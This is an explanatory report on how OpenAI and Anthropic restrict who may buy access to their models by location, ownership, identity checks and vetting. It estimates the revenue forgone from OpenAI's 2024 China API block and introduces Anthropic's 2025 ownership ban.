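# Revenue AI Developers Gave Up by Restricting Who Can Buy Access

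## How AI developers sell access and how they refuse it

A company that builds a large AI model can sell the use of it without handing over the model. The model runs in a data centre, customers send it requests over the internet, and the company charges for the replies. Because every request passes through machines that the company or a business partner controls, the company can also refuse to reply. Some developers turn away willing buyers based on where the buyers are, who owns them or whether they can prove their identity. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both do this.

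The revenue a developer loses by restricting who can buy access depends a good deal on which sales channels the restriction covers and what the developer can find out about a buyer.

### Three ways to buy

The simplest product is a subscription. Individuals pay a regular fee for a chatbot or coding assistant, and companies buy much the same product for their staff. Anthropic sells its Pro and Max plans to individuals under one set of terms and its business plans under another.

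Those business terms also govern the second route, the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The customer receives a key that identifies its account and pays for what it uses, sometimes with prepaid credit. Many API customers build products for other people, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow them to use Claude for this. One account can therefore serve thousands of people who have no dealings with the developer.

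The third route is through the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power and resell AI models alongside it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, and Microsoft's Azure cloud has long carried OpenAI's models too. The product hardly differs from what the developer sells directly. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* promises cloud customers the same models with the same performance. But the buyer has an account with the cloud company, which may set its own rules about who is eligible.

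In the summer of 2024, OpenAI was tightening its block on places it does not serve, including Hong Kong, while Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible customers there from data centres outside the territory. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* quotes Microsoft's local office as saying, "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions." Microsoft said much the same about its customers in China, the technology news site OODA Loop reported that July.

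A developer that wants its access rule to apply to sales through cloud providers has to write it into the terms of resale. Anthropic did so early. Its March 2024 terms for customers of Google's cloud limit use to the countries and regions that Anthropic supports (Anthropic, 2024). Microsoft sells Claude only to customers whose billing account is in a country where Anthropic offers the models for purchase, and warns them that Anthropic's regional policy may also apply. Amazon Web Services requires customers to complete a form before they first use an Anthropic model. However, putting a rule in the terms does not verify that customers meet it, and the country of a billing account does not show who owns the company that pays the bill.

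### Contracts, lists and what a seller can observe

AI developers restrict access mostly through contracts and the documents attached to them. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the places where customers may use its services. The terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity. They also forbid customers from providing access to people, companies or countries where American law or sanctions prohibit it. Anthropic may suspend an account if it reasonably believes, even without proof, that the customer has broken these rules. It may also end any customer's contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

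With powers that broad, a developer hardly needs a rule to drop a particular customer. But by publishing one, it warns a whole class of buyers and gives its staff and resellers a common test to apply.

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, but no list of exclusions. Any place missing from the list is unsupported. The list includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

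To apply any of these restrictions, the seller must know something about the buyer, and the evidence varies a lot in quality. The easiest evidence to get is the network address a request comes from, which usually shows the country but is easy to disguise. Some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through another country, as the news agency AFP reported in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Location checks can also block legitimate users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns travellers that they may still get an unsupported-country error after returning home, and suggests clearing their browser's cookies.

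Developers also use payment details and phone numbers to judge where a customer is. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. According to an older help page, Anthropic required Claude Pro subscribers to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one. A buyer can borrow a foreign card or phone number, but that is more trouble than switching on a VPN.

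A business registration number lets the developer confirm that a firm exists and where it is incorporated. It does not necessarily show who owns the firm, which is the hardest of these facts to establish from outside. Network traffic and payment cards do not reveal a parent company, and the parent may hold its shares through a chain of other companies in several countries, some of which disclose very little. The developer can ask about ownership, search company registers, or rely on the customer's honesty. An identity document ties an account to a real person but does not show whom that person works for.

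### Four kinds of restriction

A location rule restricts access based on where the user or the traffic is. For example, Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported OpenAI's decision to block API traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea starting in July 2024.

Under an ownership rule, a developer refuses customers based on who owns or controls them, wherever they operate. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred businesses more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places like China.

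OpenAI may require customers to verify their identity with a government-issued ID, and sometimes a selfie, before they can use certain models (*API Organization Verification*).

With vetted access, the developer approves customers one by one or through a programme. Microsoft's cloud has listed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking and coding abilities, but Anthropic alone decides who gets it and prioritises defensive cybersecurity.

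These rules can treat the same buyer quite differently. Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to buy API access to a leading American model. It has a local office, a local bank account and a Singaporean managing director, but a technology group in Hangzhou, in mainland China, owns 80 percent of it. The Decoder, an AI news site, cites the Financial Times on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and acquire American technology.

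Under a location rule, the company is an ordinary customer because its traffic and payments come from Singapore, which is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. It risks having its account suspended only if one of its engineers logs in from the parent's office in Hangzhou, which is an unsupported location.

Anthropic's ownership rule bars the company from buying access, even if it moves its servers or staff. Selling shares until the parent held 45 percent might not help either, because the rule covers any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported jurisdiction. Anthropic gives majority ownership as one example of such control, but a parent with a minority stake and the right to appoint the board might still count as being in control.

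The company would probably pass an identity check, since its registration number and its managing director's passport are both genuine. A director with a mainland Chinese passport might not pass, because OpenAI accepts ID only from what it calls its supported countries and territories. If those are the same places as on its API list, the identity check also restricts access by location, based on which country issued the person's ID.

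The outcome of vetting is unpredictable. If the company looks for security flaws in hospital software, its purpose is the sort Anthropic favours for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could equally refuse it because of its parent company. A developer with only a location rule keeps this customer's revenue, while one that enforces an ownership rule loses it.

### The reasons developers give

The broadest reason for restricting access is to prevent ordinary misuse. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company checks documents to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. Requiring a passport makes it easier to keep out a fraudster who tries to return.

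Anthropic gives a more specific argument for the ownership rule, about military use. It argues that companies under Chinese control face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they cannot easily resist, whatever their employees would prefer. Their use of Claude could then end up serving the Chinese military. If the premise is right, the risk depends on a company's parent rather than its location, so a location rule would not address it. However, the argument is about what could happen, and Anthropic's announcement does not cite a customer that had been compelled in this way.

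The same announcement raises the fear of copying through distillation, in which one developer sends another's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires only the stronger model's output, which anyone with an API account can buy. The result is often a cheap approximation of abilities that were expensive to create. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers in any country from training competing models on its services without approval. ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* predicted that OpenAI's 2024 block would especially hurt makers of apps built on ChatGPT and Chinese developers who were training their own models on OpenAI's output. A developer that blocks a distiller loses a paying customer, but one that may have been preparing to take other customers away.

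Sanctions and export controls can legally oblige an American company to refuse a sale, in which case the refusal is not its choice. The 1260H list, named after a section of the defence act for 2021, works differently. It is the Pentagon's list of companies that it says are linked to China's military. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and either has ties of ownership, control or affiliation to certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies, or contributes to what the Pentagon calls military-civil fusion. The update of June 8, 2026 added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. Tencent, a third, had been on the list since 2025.

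Being listed mainly affects a company's dealings with the Pentagon. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew procurement contracts with listed companies, and a year later the ban extends to many goods and services they produce. The Pentagon also may not contract with firms that share a lobbyist with a listed company. Alibaba won a ruling on that lobbying ban in October (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026), but it was still on the list in late November (McCarthy, *Alibaba’s U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*, 2026).

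None of these provisions forbids an American developer from selling Alibaba access to a model. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the list carries few immediate legal repercussions, though many people see a listing as a sign that harsher trade restrictions may follow. A developer that refuses a company because it is on the list is therefore being cautious rather than obeying an order. The list names nearly 200 companies, which makes it much narrower than Anthropic's ownership rule, which applies to every majority-Chinese-owned business in the world, including the hypothetical firm in Singapore.

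### China's own barriers

Developers and the Chinese government both keep American chatbots out of China. The government does not permit ChatGPT or Claude to operate there as public services, although the legal basis is less direct than a ban. The main text, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has been in force since August 15, 2023, and names no product. It sets conditions for anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must keep prohibited political content out of their output. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Article 20 requires the internet regulator to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures and other necessary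 measures" against services from abroad that do not comply. The accounting firm PwC (2023) reads this as a legal basis for blocking foreign AI services.

OpenAI excluded China when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before the Measures took effect, so the Measures cannot be the original reason for ChatGPT's absence there. Once they were in effect, though, OpenAI could not have opened the Chinese consumer market just by reversing its decision.

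Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutions that use generative AI without providing it to the public, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reads the Measures the same way. The exemption would seem to cover a Chinese manufacturer that used an American model to check its own code, but not a start-up that built a public chatbot on the same API. Microsoft's conduct loosely fits this division. In October 2024 it stopped offering OpenAI's models to individual developers in mainland China, citing unspecified regulatory requirements, but kept the service open to enterprises, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. The sales that an American developer could have given up in China were therefore mostly sales to businesses, since Chinese rules impeded selling chatbot subscriptions to the public whatever the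 developer decided.

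## What counts as revenue forgone

Revenue forgone is what a developer would have earned over a period if it had never adopted an access restriction, minus what it actually earned over that period. It has to be estimated, because the developer's accounts do not record the sales it would have made to the customers it turned away.

Comparing sales before and after the rule is simpler, but very misleading when a company is growing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Anthropic introduced its ownership rule between those two periods. Its revenue still rose fourteenfold, though it might have risen slightly more without the rule.

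The total of the banned customers' past bills is a closer estimate of revenue forgone, but some of those customers keep buying by other means. The rule may also drive away people it was not meant for, and the developer may be able to sell the freed computing capacity to someone else.

### The formula

Suppose the excluded customers would have spent B with the developer over a year without the rule. They still spend a share of that, λ (lambda), through other routes, such as a reseller or an account in another person's name. The developer also loses C in sales to customers the rule was not aimed at, such as a traveller locked out by a location check or a firm that refuses to send anyone a copy of its director's passport. The developer uses the machines that would have served the excluded customers to sell R of extra service to others.

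Without the rule, the developer would have received B + C on top of its remaining sales. With the rule, it receives λB + R on top of those same sales. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net revenue forgone, N:

N = (1 − λ)B + C − R

Suppose, as an invented example, that B is $300 million and λ is 0.25, so $75 million still arrives and $225 million does not. Let C be $15 million and R be $80 million. Then N is 225 + 15 − 80, or $160 million, a little over half of what the excluded customers would have spent. If the developer's gross margin is 50 percent, meaning it keeps half of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, it has given up $80 million of gross profit.

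The estimate of N is sensitive to λ, the hardest quantity to observe. A developer can estimate B from past bills, but λ depends on customers who are hiding their identity. In the example, N would be $235 million if nobody got round the rule and $85 million if half the spending continued. Two analysts who agree on every past bill could therefore publish figures that differ almost threefold. When a company names a cost in public, the number is probably closer to B than to N, because B is the part it can look up.

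### Losses that belong under another heading

B should include only sales the developer was legally free to make. If sanctions already forbid a sale, a company rule against the same sale costs nothing extra. The law can also change. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) summarises warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that future American orders or laws could stop the company from serving customers linked to China. If that happened, the revenue forgone under Anthropic's own rule would drop to zero for those customers from that day on, even though its sales to them would not change.

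The buyer's government can close a market too. For China, B should therefore include business use but not consumer chatbot subscriptions, which the government would have blocked anyway. Zhou notes that the prospectus also warns of Chinese measures against American models, and these would reduce B further.

Delay is harder to classify. If a customer orders a machine in March and receives it in June, the revenue is only delayed, unless the customer cancels while waiting. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) puts the average processing time for American export licences at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. In the council's industry survey, 82 percent of companies had licences pending for items with comparable alternatives from non-American suppliers. A buyer with such an alternative can easily cancel and buy elsewhere.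 With API access, the developer loses some revenue even if the customer waits, since a firm that waits three weeks for an identity check will not usually go back and send the requests it would have sent in the meantime.

Profit forgone is revenue forgone less the costs the developer avoids by not serving the customer. Tully puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion and its computing costs at $5.6 billion, or about 48 cents per dollar of sales, so the example's invented 50 percent margin is plausible. But a developer avoids those costs only if it can stop paying for the machines. According to Tully, 70 percent of the value of Anthropic's $630 billion in computing contracts is non-cancellable. If the developer in the example had to keep paying for its idle machines, losing $160 million in revenue would reduce its profit by nearly $160 million, about twice the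 earlier answer. That loss should fall toward the earlier answer over several years, as the developer lets old contracts lapse and rents less.

### Run-rate revenue and a year's revenue

AI companies often describe their size by run-rate revenue, which scales about a month of recent revenue up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds its monthly subscription income multiplied by 12.

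A run rate is close to a normal year's revenue if sales are steady, but it can be far too high or too low if they are growing quickly. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, while its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The run rate was almost double because it was based on December's sales, which were much higher than those for most of the year. But $9 billion was far too low as an estimate of revenue for 2026. The run rate passed $30 billion some four months later, as Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reported, and Sacra gives actual revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

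Estimates of a restriction's cost also depend on whether they use a run rate or a full year's revenue. Imagine a group of banned customers who would have spent $10 million in January and 10 percent more each month after that. They would have spent about $214 million over the full year, while their annual run rate would have risen from $120 million in January to $342 million in December. A spokesperson could truthfully call any of these the annual cost of the ban. Anthropic has given a rough cost for its ownership rule, and the size of that loss depends partly on whether the figure is a run rate or a full-year total.

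Sales through cloud companies create another ambiguity. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue when a customer buys through a partner, although the partner keeps some of the money. An estimate of B that includes cloud customers will therefore overstate what would have reached Anthropic unless it excludes the partners' share.

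### Full data centres, departing customers and future rivals

Suppose every machine a developer can rent is busy and other customers are waiting for service. When the developer bans one group, waiting customers take that group's place almost at once. If they pay the same prices, R equals (1 − λ)B + C and N is zero. The rule then costs the developer no revenue, however large the refused customers' bills were.

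If the developer has idle machines, it could have served both groups. Its sales to newcomers would have happened anyway, so they do not belong in R. A company that bans a hundred customers and signs two hundred new ones has replaced the lost revenue only if the ban freed capacity that the new customers needed.

A shortage of machines is a good reason to expect a small loss in the first few months. It is a weaker reason over several years, because a developer that had kept the banned customers could have planned for them and rented more machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, higher than Tully's total, and expects the company to need more. A company buying on that scale could presumably have served a few hundred million dollars of extra demand, unless the whole industry was short of chips.

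If a banned customer would have left anyway, the developer loses only the revenue from the months the customer would have stayed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If one of them spends $1 million a month and would have switched to a cheaper model after four months, banning it costs the developer $4 million that year rather than $12 million. Nobody can know when a particular customer would have left, but a developer can check how many similar customers left when no rule applied to them.

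An estimate of revenue lost from banned customers should also consider how much the customers who stayed increased their spending. Tully reports that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900 in the prospectus. In a market growing this fast, an estimate that holds the banned customers' spending at its old level is probably too low, even after allowing for those who would have left anyway.

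The most awkward case is distillation, where a customer's purchases help it build a competing product. Suppose a firm would pay a developer $5 million for API access and later take $20 million of the developer's business. Refusing to sell to that firm costs the developer $5 million in the year of the purchases, but saves it a net $15 million over a longer period because the access would have made the firm a stronger rival.

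But refusing to sell can also create rivals. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military applications. It compares restricted goods with goods that narrowly escaped the restriction. Chinese firms that had relied on the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. More patents do not necessarily mean lost sales for American companies, and those firms were not buying AI models. Still, the long-run effect on competition could go either way. It seems better to calculate N over a fixed period, such as a year, and discuss future rivals separately than to include a guess about them in the total.

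### How economists measure sales lost to export controls

American controls on exports to China raise the same problem of estimating sales that did not happen, and economists have much better data on them than on AI developers' customers. In a US-China Business Council survey covered by Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls, Survey Shows* (2025), nearly half of the respondents said they had lost sales to international competitors because of the controls, and 56 percent reported losing sales to Chinese ones. These figures show how many companies reported losses, not how much revenue they lost, and exporters have a reason to stress the harm. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, instead modelled what would happen to American chipmakers if the controls led to a complete break with the Chinese market. Its results are a forecast for an extreme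 case and depend on the model's assumptions.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead looks at what happened to real suppliers. The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence, and it refuses most licences. When a Chinese company goes on a list, its American suppliers face a restriction that starts on a known date. The researchers matched the lists with a database of who sells to whom, then examined the accounts of 655 American exporters to China, 126 of which had a customer on a list.

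The researchers compared each affected supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before the listing to three years after. The unaffected firms are used to estimate what would have happened without the rule. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Nobody can prove that, but the researchers found no sign that the groups' dealings with Chinese customers were diverging before the listing.

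The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison group. This figure is based on total revenue, so it is net, like N. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. That estimate is less precise, but it is consistent with the earlier point about costs that continue after the customer has gone.

The study also gives some idea of how large C and R can be. American suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list at a rate 50 to 75 percent higher than otherwise, and took on fewer new ones. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that these customers would pass the goods on to listed firms. C can therefore be large when a seller has such fears. R was close to zero because the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

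Crosignani and colleagues also estimate that the affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. That figure reflects what investors expected in the weeks around each announcement, not lost sales. The suppliers' share prices later recovered, according to *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a study of American mutual funds.

By contrast, Crosignani and colleagues estimate that revenue rose by roughly 14 to 17 percent at firms in allied countries that already sold to the listed Chinese companies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, finds the same effect in monthly trade data from 2017 to 2024. It compares exports of restricted chip products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere and of unrestricted chip products to China, before and after each round of controls. American chip exports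 to China fell by 21 to 36 percent, depending on the method. Exports of chip-making equipment to China from the other economies in the study, chiefly the European Union, Japan and Singapore, rose by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year.

Bonnet and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in American equipment exports, so the $11.45 billion should not be treated as the American loss. China was buying more equipment in total, partly because its firms feared that European and Japanese controls would come next. A rival's gain after a restriction can include sales the restricted seller would never have made.

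The 8.6 percent should not be applied to AI developers either. Unlike an export control, a developer's own rule doesn't bind other American sellers, so a refused customer may be able to buy a similar model from one of them. The customer is then less likely to evade the rule, which lowers λ and raises the loss. But computing capacity is also much easier to redirect than a production line for specialised equipment. A server that was handling a banned customer's requests can switch to someone else's almost immediately, so if people are waiting for service, R could be far larger for an AI developer than for these exporters.

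## Restriction by location: OpenAI's 2024 block on API traffic from China

China was already missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Developers there used the API anyway, and OpenAI did little to stop them until June 2024, when it emailed customers that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on July 9. OpenAI had given up potential sales by leaving China off the list, but the July block could end only the sales it was already making there.

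### How developers in China used the API

Developers in China needed an OpenAI account to get API access. According to ChinaTalk, they opened accounts through a VPN and then obtained API keys in the usual way. OpenAI blocked Chinese network addresses from the ChatGPT website, but for about a year before the emails, developers reported that they could call the API from inside China without a VPN. Some of these calls failed, so OpenAI may well have known where they were coming from. The newsletter item *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* cites the Securities Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, for the view that OpenAI had enforced its geographic limits only lightly.

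Many developers routed their API requests through proxies and servers abroad, Chen reported in *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Some companies ran proxy servers outside China and used them to build services for others on OpenAI's models, according to heise's *OpenAI warns Chinese*. A request relayed this way looked to OpenAI like one from Singapore or California.

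An anonymous industry insider told Chen that some Chinese start-ups were building apps on OpenAI's models and that these apps generated revenue for OpenAI. The insider did not say how much.

### The emails of June 2024

Late on Monday, June 24, 2024, OpenAI began emailing users to say that it had detected traffic from a region it did not support and would take further measures against such traffic from July 9 (Baptista and Mo, 2024, *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as U.S. company plans API restrictions*, Reuters). By the next day, Chinese AI companies were offering to take over the affected customers.

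OpenAI's guidelines already allowed it to block or suspend accounts used from unsupported countries, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described the change as enforcement of an existing rule. Developers in China told ChinaTalk that the barrier was familiar but that OpenAI had now made it official. The block took effect on July 9.

OpenAI said little about its reasons for the block. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support, but did not explain why it had waited until then. The South China Morning Post got no further explanation either.

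The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* treated the block as part of a campaign against misuse. OpenAI had recently reported covert propaganda operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and in February 2024 it had closed accounts used by five state-linked hacking groups. ChinaTalk suggested another reason, the risk that rivals would distil OpenAI's models. But a propaganda team or a determined rival could rent a server abroad as easily as a start-up could, so blocking Chinese network addresses would have been a weak defence against either.

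The political setting probably mattered more. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop hostile ones from training AI models on rented machines. In early May, Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed AI models, the kind OpenAI sells, and members of Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, which would give the department clearer powers to impose them. The Treasury was preparing limits on American investment in Chinese AI. None of this made OpenAI's API sales illegal. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that neither government had forced the company to act and called the decision "likely prophylactic". The timing fits that explanation, but there is little other evidence for it.

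### Developers in supported countries

OpenAI's warning also reached people who believed they were following the rules. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2024) described a developer who used the API only from a server in the United States and from Dnipro, a Ukrainian city where OpenAI allows access. The developer wrote to OpenAI and received an automated apology saying that OpenAI did not serve the region. Another recipient, who reported using the API in Spain and Switzerland, asked OpenAI which API key and region had triggered the email.

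Developers often use a separate API key for each project, and OpenAI's warning did not identify the key involved. One developer with several keys posted about this on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. After repeated inquiries, the support team said that some of the developer's traffic, probably about 5 percent, had come from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau before June 2. The traffic had passed through a Cloudflare Worker, a small program that runs in a Cloudflare data centre near the app's user. A request from a visitor in Hong Kong could therefore reach OpenAI from Hong Kong, even if the developer did no business there.

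The developer advised others to accept traffic only from supported regions. If a developer does that, OpenAI loses 5% of the account's sales. If OpenAI suspends the account instead, it loses all of them, and the other 95% belongs in C, the sales lost from customers the rule was not aimed at. A few complaints are not enough to establish how often this happened. But the reply from support shows that OpenAI had records of where API traffic came from some weeks before it sent the emails, so it could probably have estimated what the block would cost.

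### Microsoft kept selling

Microsoft did not follow OpenAI. It told PYMNTS that its Azure service in China was unchanged (*Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*), and it advertised to the displaced customers. On June 25, its official account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat published a step-by-step guide to moving from OpenAI's API to Azure. ChinaTalk found that customers had to apply with company information or a work email address, and that approval had so far been fairly easy. Some customers said they had used the service to train their own models, which Microsoft said broke its terms. According to the investor and writer Kevin Xu, whom ChinaTalk quotes, Microsoft's regional sales teams had ambitious quotas to fill and treated OpenAI's exit as an opportunity. OpenAI, a start-up, had no such quota in China.

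Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that individual developers there lost their only authorised route to the API when Microsoft dropped them on October 21. Companies with business accounts could keep using the service. A developer told Yicai Global that Microsoft's sales staff had assured customers in June that the service would not run into regulatory obstacles.

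Sales through Azure reduced OpenAI's loss because OpenAI received part of what Microsoft earned. Yicai Global puts that share at 20 percent of Microsoft's income from selling the models. In June 2024, the technology business publication The Information reported that the Azure share provided $170 million of OpenAI's $3.4 billion in annualised revenue. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models had been running at about $1 billion a year in March, so OpenAI was getting roughly a fifth.

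Suppose a Chinese company had been paying OpenAI $100,000 a year and moved all of that spending to Azure. OpenAI would then receive $20,000 a year and forgo $80,000.

The loss of profit would be much smaller. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $2.65 billion on providing its services, which left an average of 28 cents of each dollar as gross profit. At that margin, OpenAI had been making $28,000 of gross profit from the company in the example. The $20,000 from Azure came with few costs, because Microsoft ran the machines, so OpenAI would have given up only about $8,000. The loss would be larger if the API was more profitable than OpenAI's business as a whole, which it may have been. But OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its own sales, as The Decoder's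 *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* explains, and the loss would be smaller if the $2.65 billion leaves out those payments.

OpenAI's share of Azure sales offsets its loss only when the customer moved to Azure because of the block. Azure had been selling OpenAI's models to businesses in Hong Kong since March 2023, and OpenAI would have received its share of those sales even without the block.

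### An upper bound on the loss

There appears to be no official figure for the revenue OpenAI lost to the block. A search found no statement by OpenAI about its sales in China, and Zitron's report on the audited accounts does not break the figures down by country or product. OpenAI's total API revenue and the share of it that could have come from China still give a rough upper limit on the loss.

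Published estimates of OpenAI's API revenue differ by about a factor of two. The Information reported that API revenue had reached an annualised $1 billion by March 2024, three times its level in mid-2023. *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue* (dschwarz, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, put it at only $510 million in June. Phillips explained in a comment that the higher figure looked odd because, combined with what FutureSearch knew about ChatGPT subscriptions, it implied that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by just $200 million between the start of April and mid-June, after growing by $1.2 billion in the first three months of the year.

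Later evidence supports the higher estimate. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison (2024), saw financial documents in which OpenAI expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology. The audited total was also $3.7 billion. The $1 billion may include OpenAI's share of Azure sales, which the block did not affect, so treating all of it as direct API revenue errs towards a higher ceiling.

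China's share is much harder to estimate. The 5 percent in the forum thread describes one developer's app, and there is no sign that the app was typical. The Information reported that in March 2024 TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models on Azure, about a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from them. Chinese-owned companies could therefore be very large customers. But TikTok operates in many countries, so its spending is weak evidence of how much traffic came from China. It was also buying through Microsoft, where a large company could get a proper contract. Customers using OpenAI's own API from China had to rely on VPNs, proxies and accounts that OpenAI could close at any time, and were probably mostly smaller firms.

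Allowing 10 percent for such customers seems generous, though the figure is a judgement. The table shows the resulting ceiling and a lower estimate that is perhaps closer to what happened.

| Assumption | Ceiling | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API revenue, 2024 | $1 billion | $830 million, after removing the Azure share |
| Share from mainland China and Hong Kong | 10 percent | 5 percent |
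| Blocked spending that still reached OpenAI | None | Half |
| Freed capacity resold to others | None | None |
| Revenue forgone over a full year | $100 million | About $21 million |

The ceiling equals 2.7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The block was in force for only 176 days of that year, so it could have cost OpenAI at most about $48 million in 2024. The ceiling assumes that China's share was 10 percent, and each additional percentage point would add $10 million a year. Even at 25 percent, TikTok's share of the Azure business, the annual loss would be $250 million, or less than 7 percent of revenue.

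These figures are based on OpenAI's size in 2024. Its revenue rose to $13.07 billion in 2025, and if Chinese demand had grown at the same pace, the annual ceiling would have risen to about $350 million. That assumes Chinese developers would have kept choosing OpenAI as domestic models improved, which becomes less plausible with each year after the block.

### A sacrifice, or an old rule enforced

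OpenAI arguably made a real sacrifice. It had paying customers in China and some idea of where their traffic came from, and no law required it to cut them off. The best evidence for this is that Microsoft openly went on selling the same models to businesses in China. OpenAI could presumably have asked its Chinese business customers to register, as Microsoft did, and kept their full payments instead of a fifth of them.

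The argument that OpenAI gave up very little, because it was only enforcing an old rule in a market it could not openly serve, holds for the consumer market but less so for businesses that used the models internally. Under China's 2023 rules on public AI services, a start-up that resold ChatGPT's answers to the Chinese public through a proxy was at risk from its own government as well as from OpenAI, and might not have remained a customer for long. The rules exempted internal use by businesses, and Microsoft was serving those customers.

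The second view still seems more accurate for July 2024. OpenAI had never agreed to make the sales at stake, many of the customers could continue through a proxy or Azure, and even the upper estimate of the loss is small next to OpenAI's growth at the time. Its annualised revenue had roughly doubled in the six months before the emails. Losing $100 million a year would have equalled about two weeks of that growth.

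OpenAI may have given up more revenue through its earlier decision to leave China off the list than through the block itself. That decision would have excluded every business that wanted OpenAI's models but was unwilling to use a VPN to get them, and no published figure gives even a rough size for that group. Demand through Microsoft suggests that the group was not trivially small. In November 2026, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Azure, mainly for OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. However, ByteDance is unusually large and has offices around the world, so much of its use may be outside China, where a location rule would not have stopped OpenAI from selling to it directly.

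## Restriction by ownership: Anthropic's 2025 ban and its stated cost

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, such as China, from using Claude, wherever those organisations operated. Its terms already prohibited use in those regions, but Anthropic said that companies from them kept gaining access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A Chinese company's office in Singapore can satisfy a location rule because its traffic and payments come from a permitted country.

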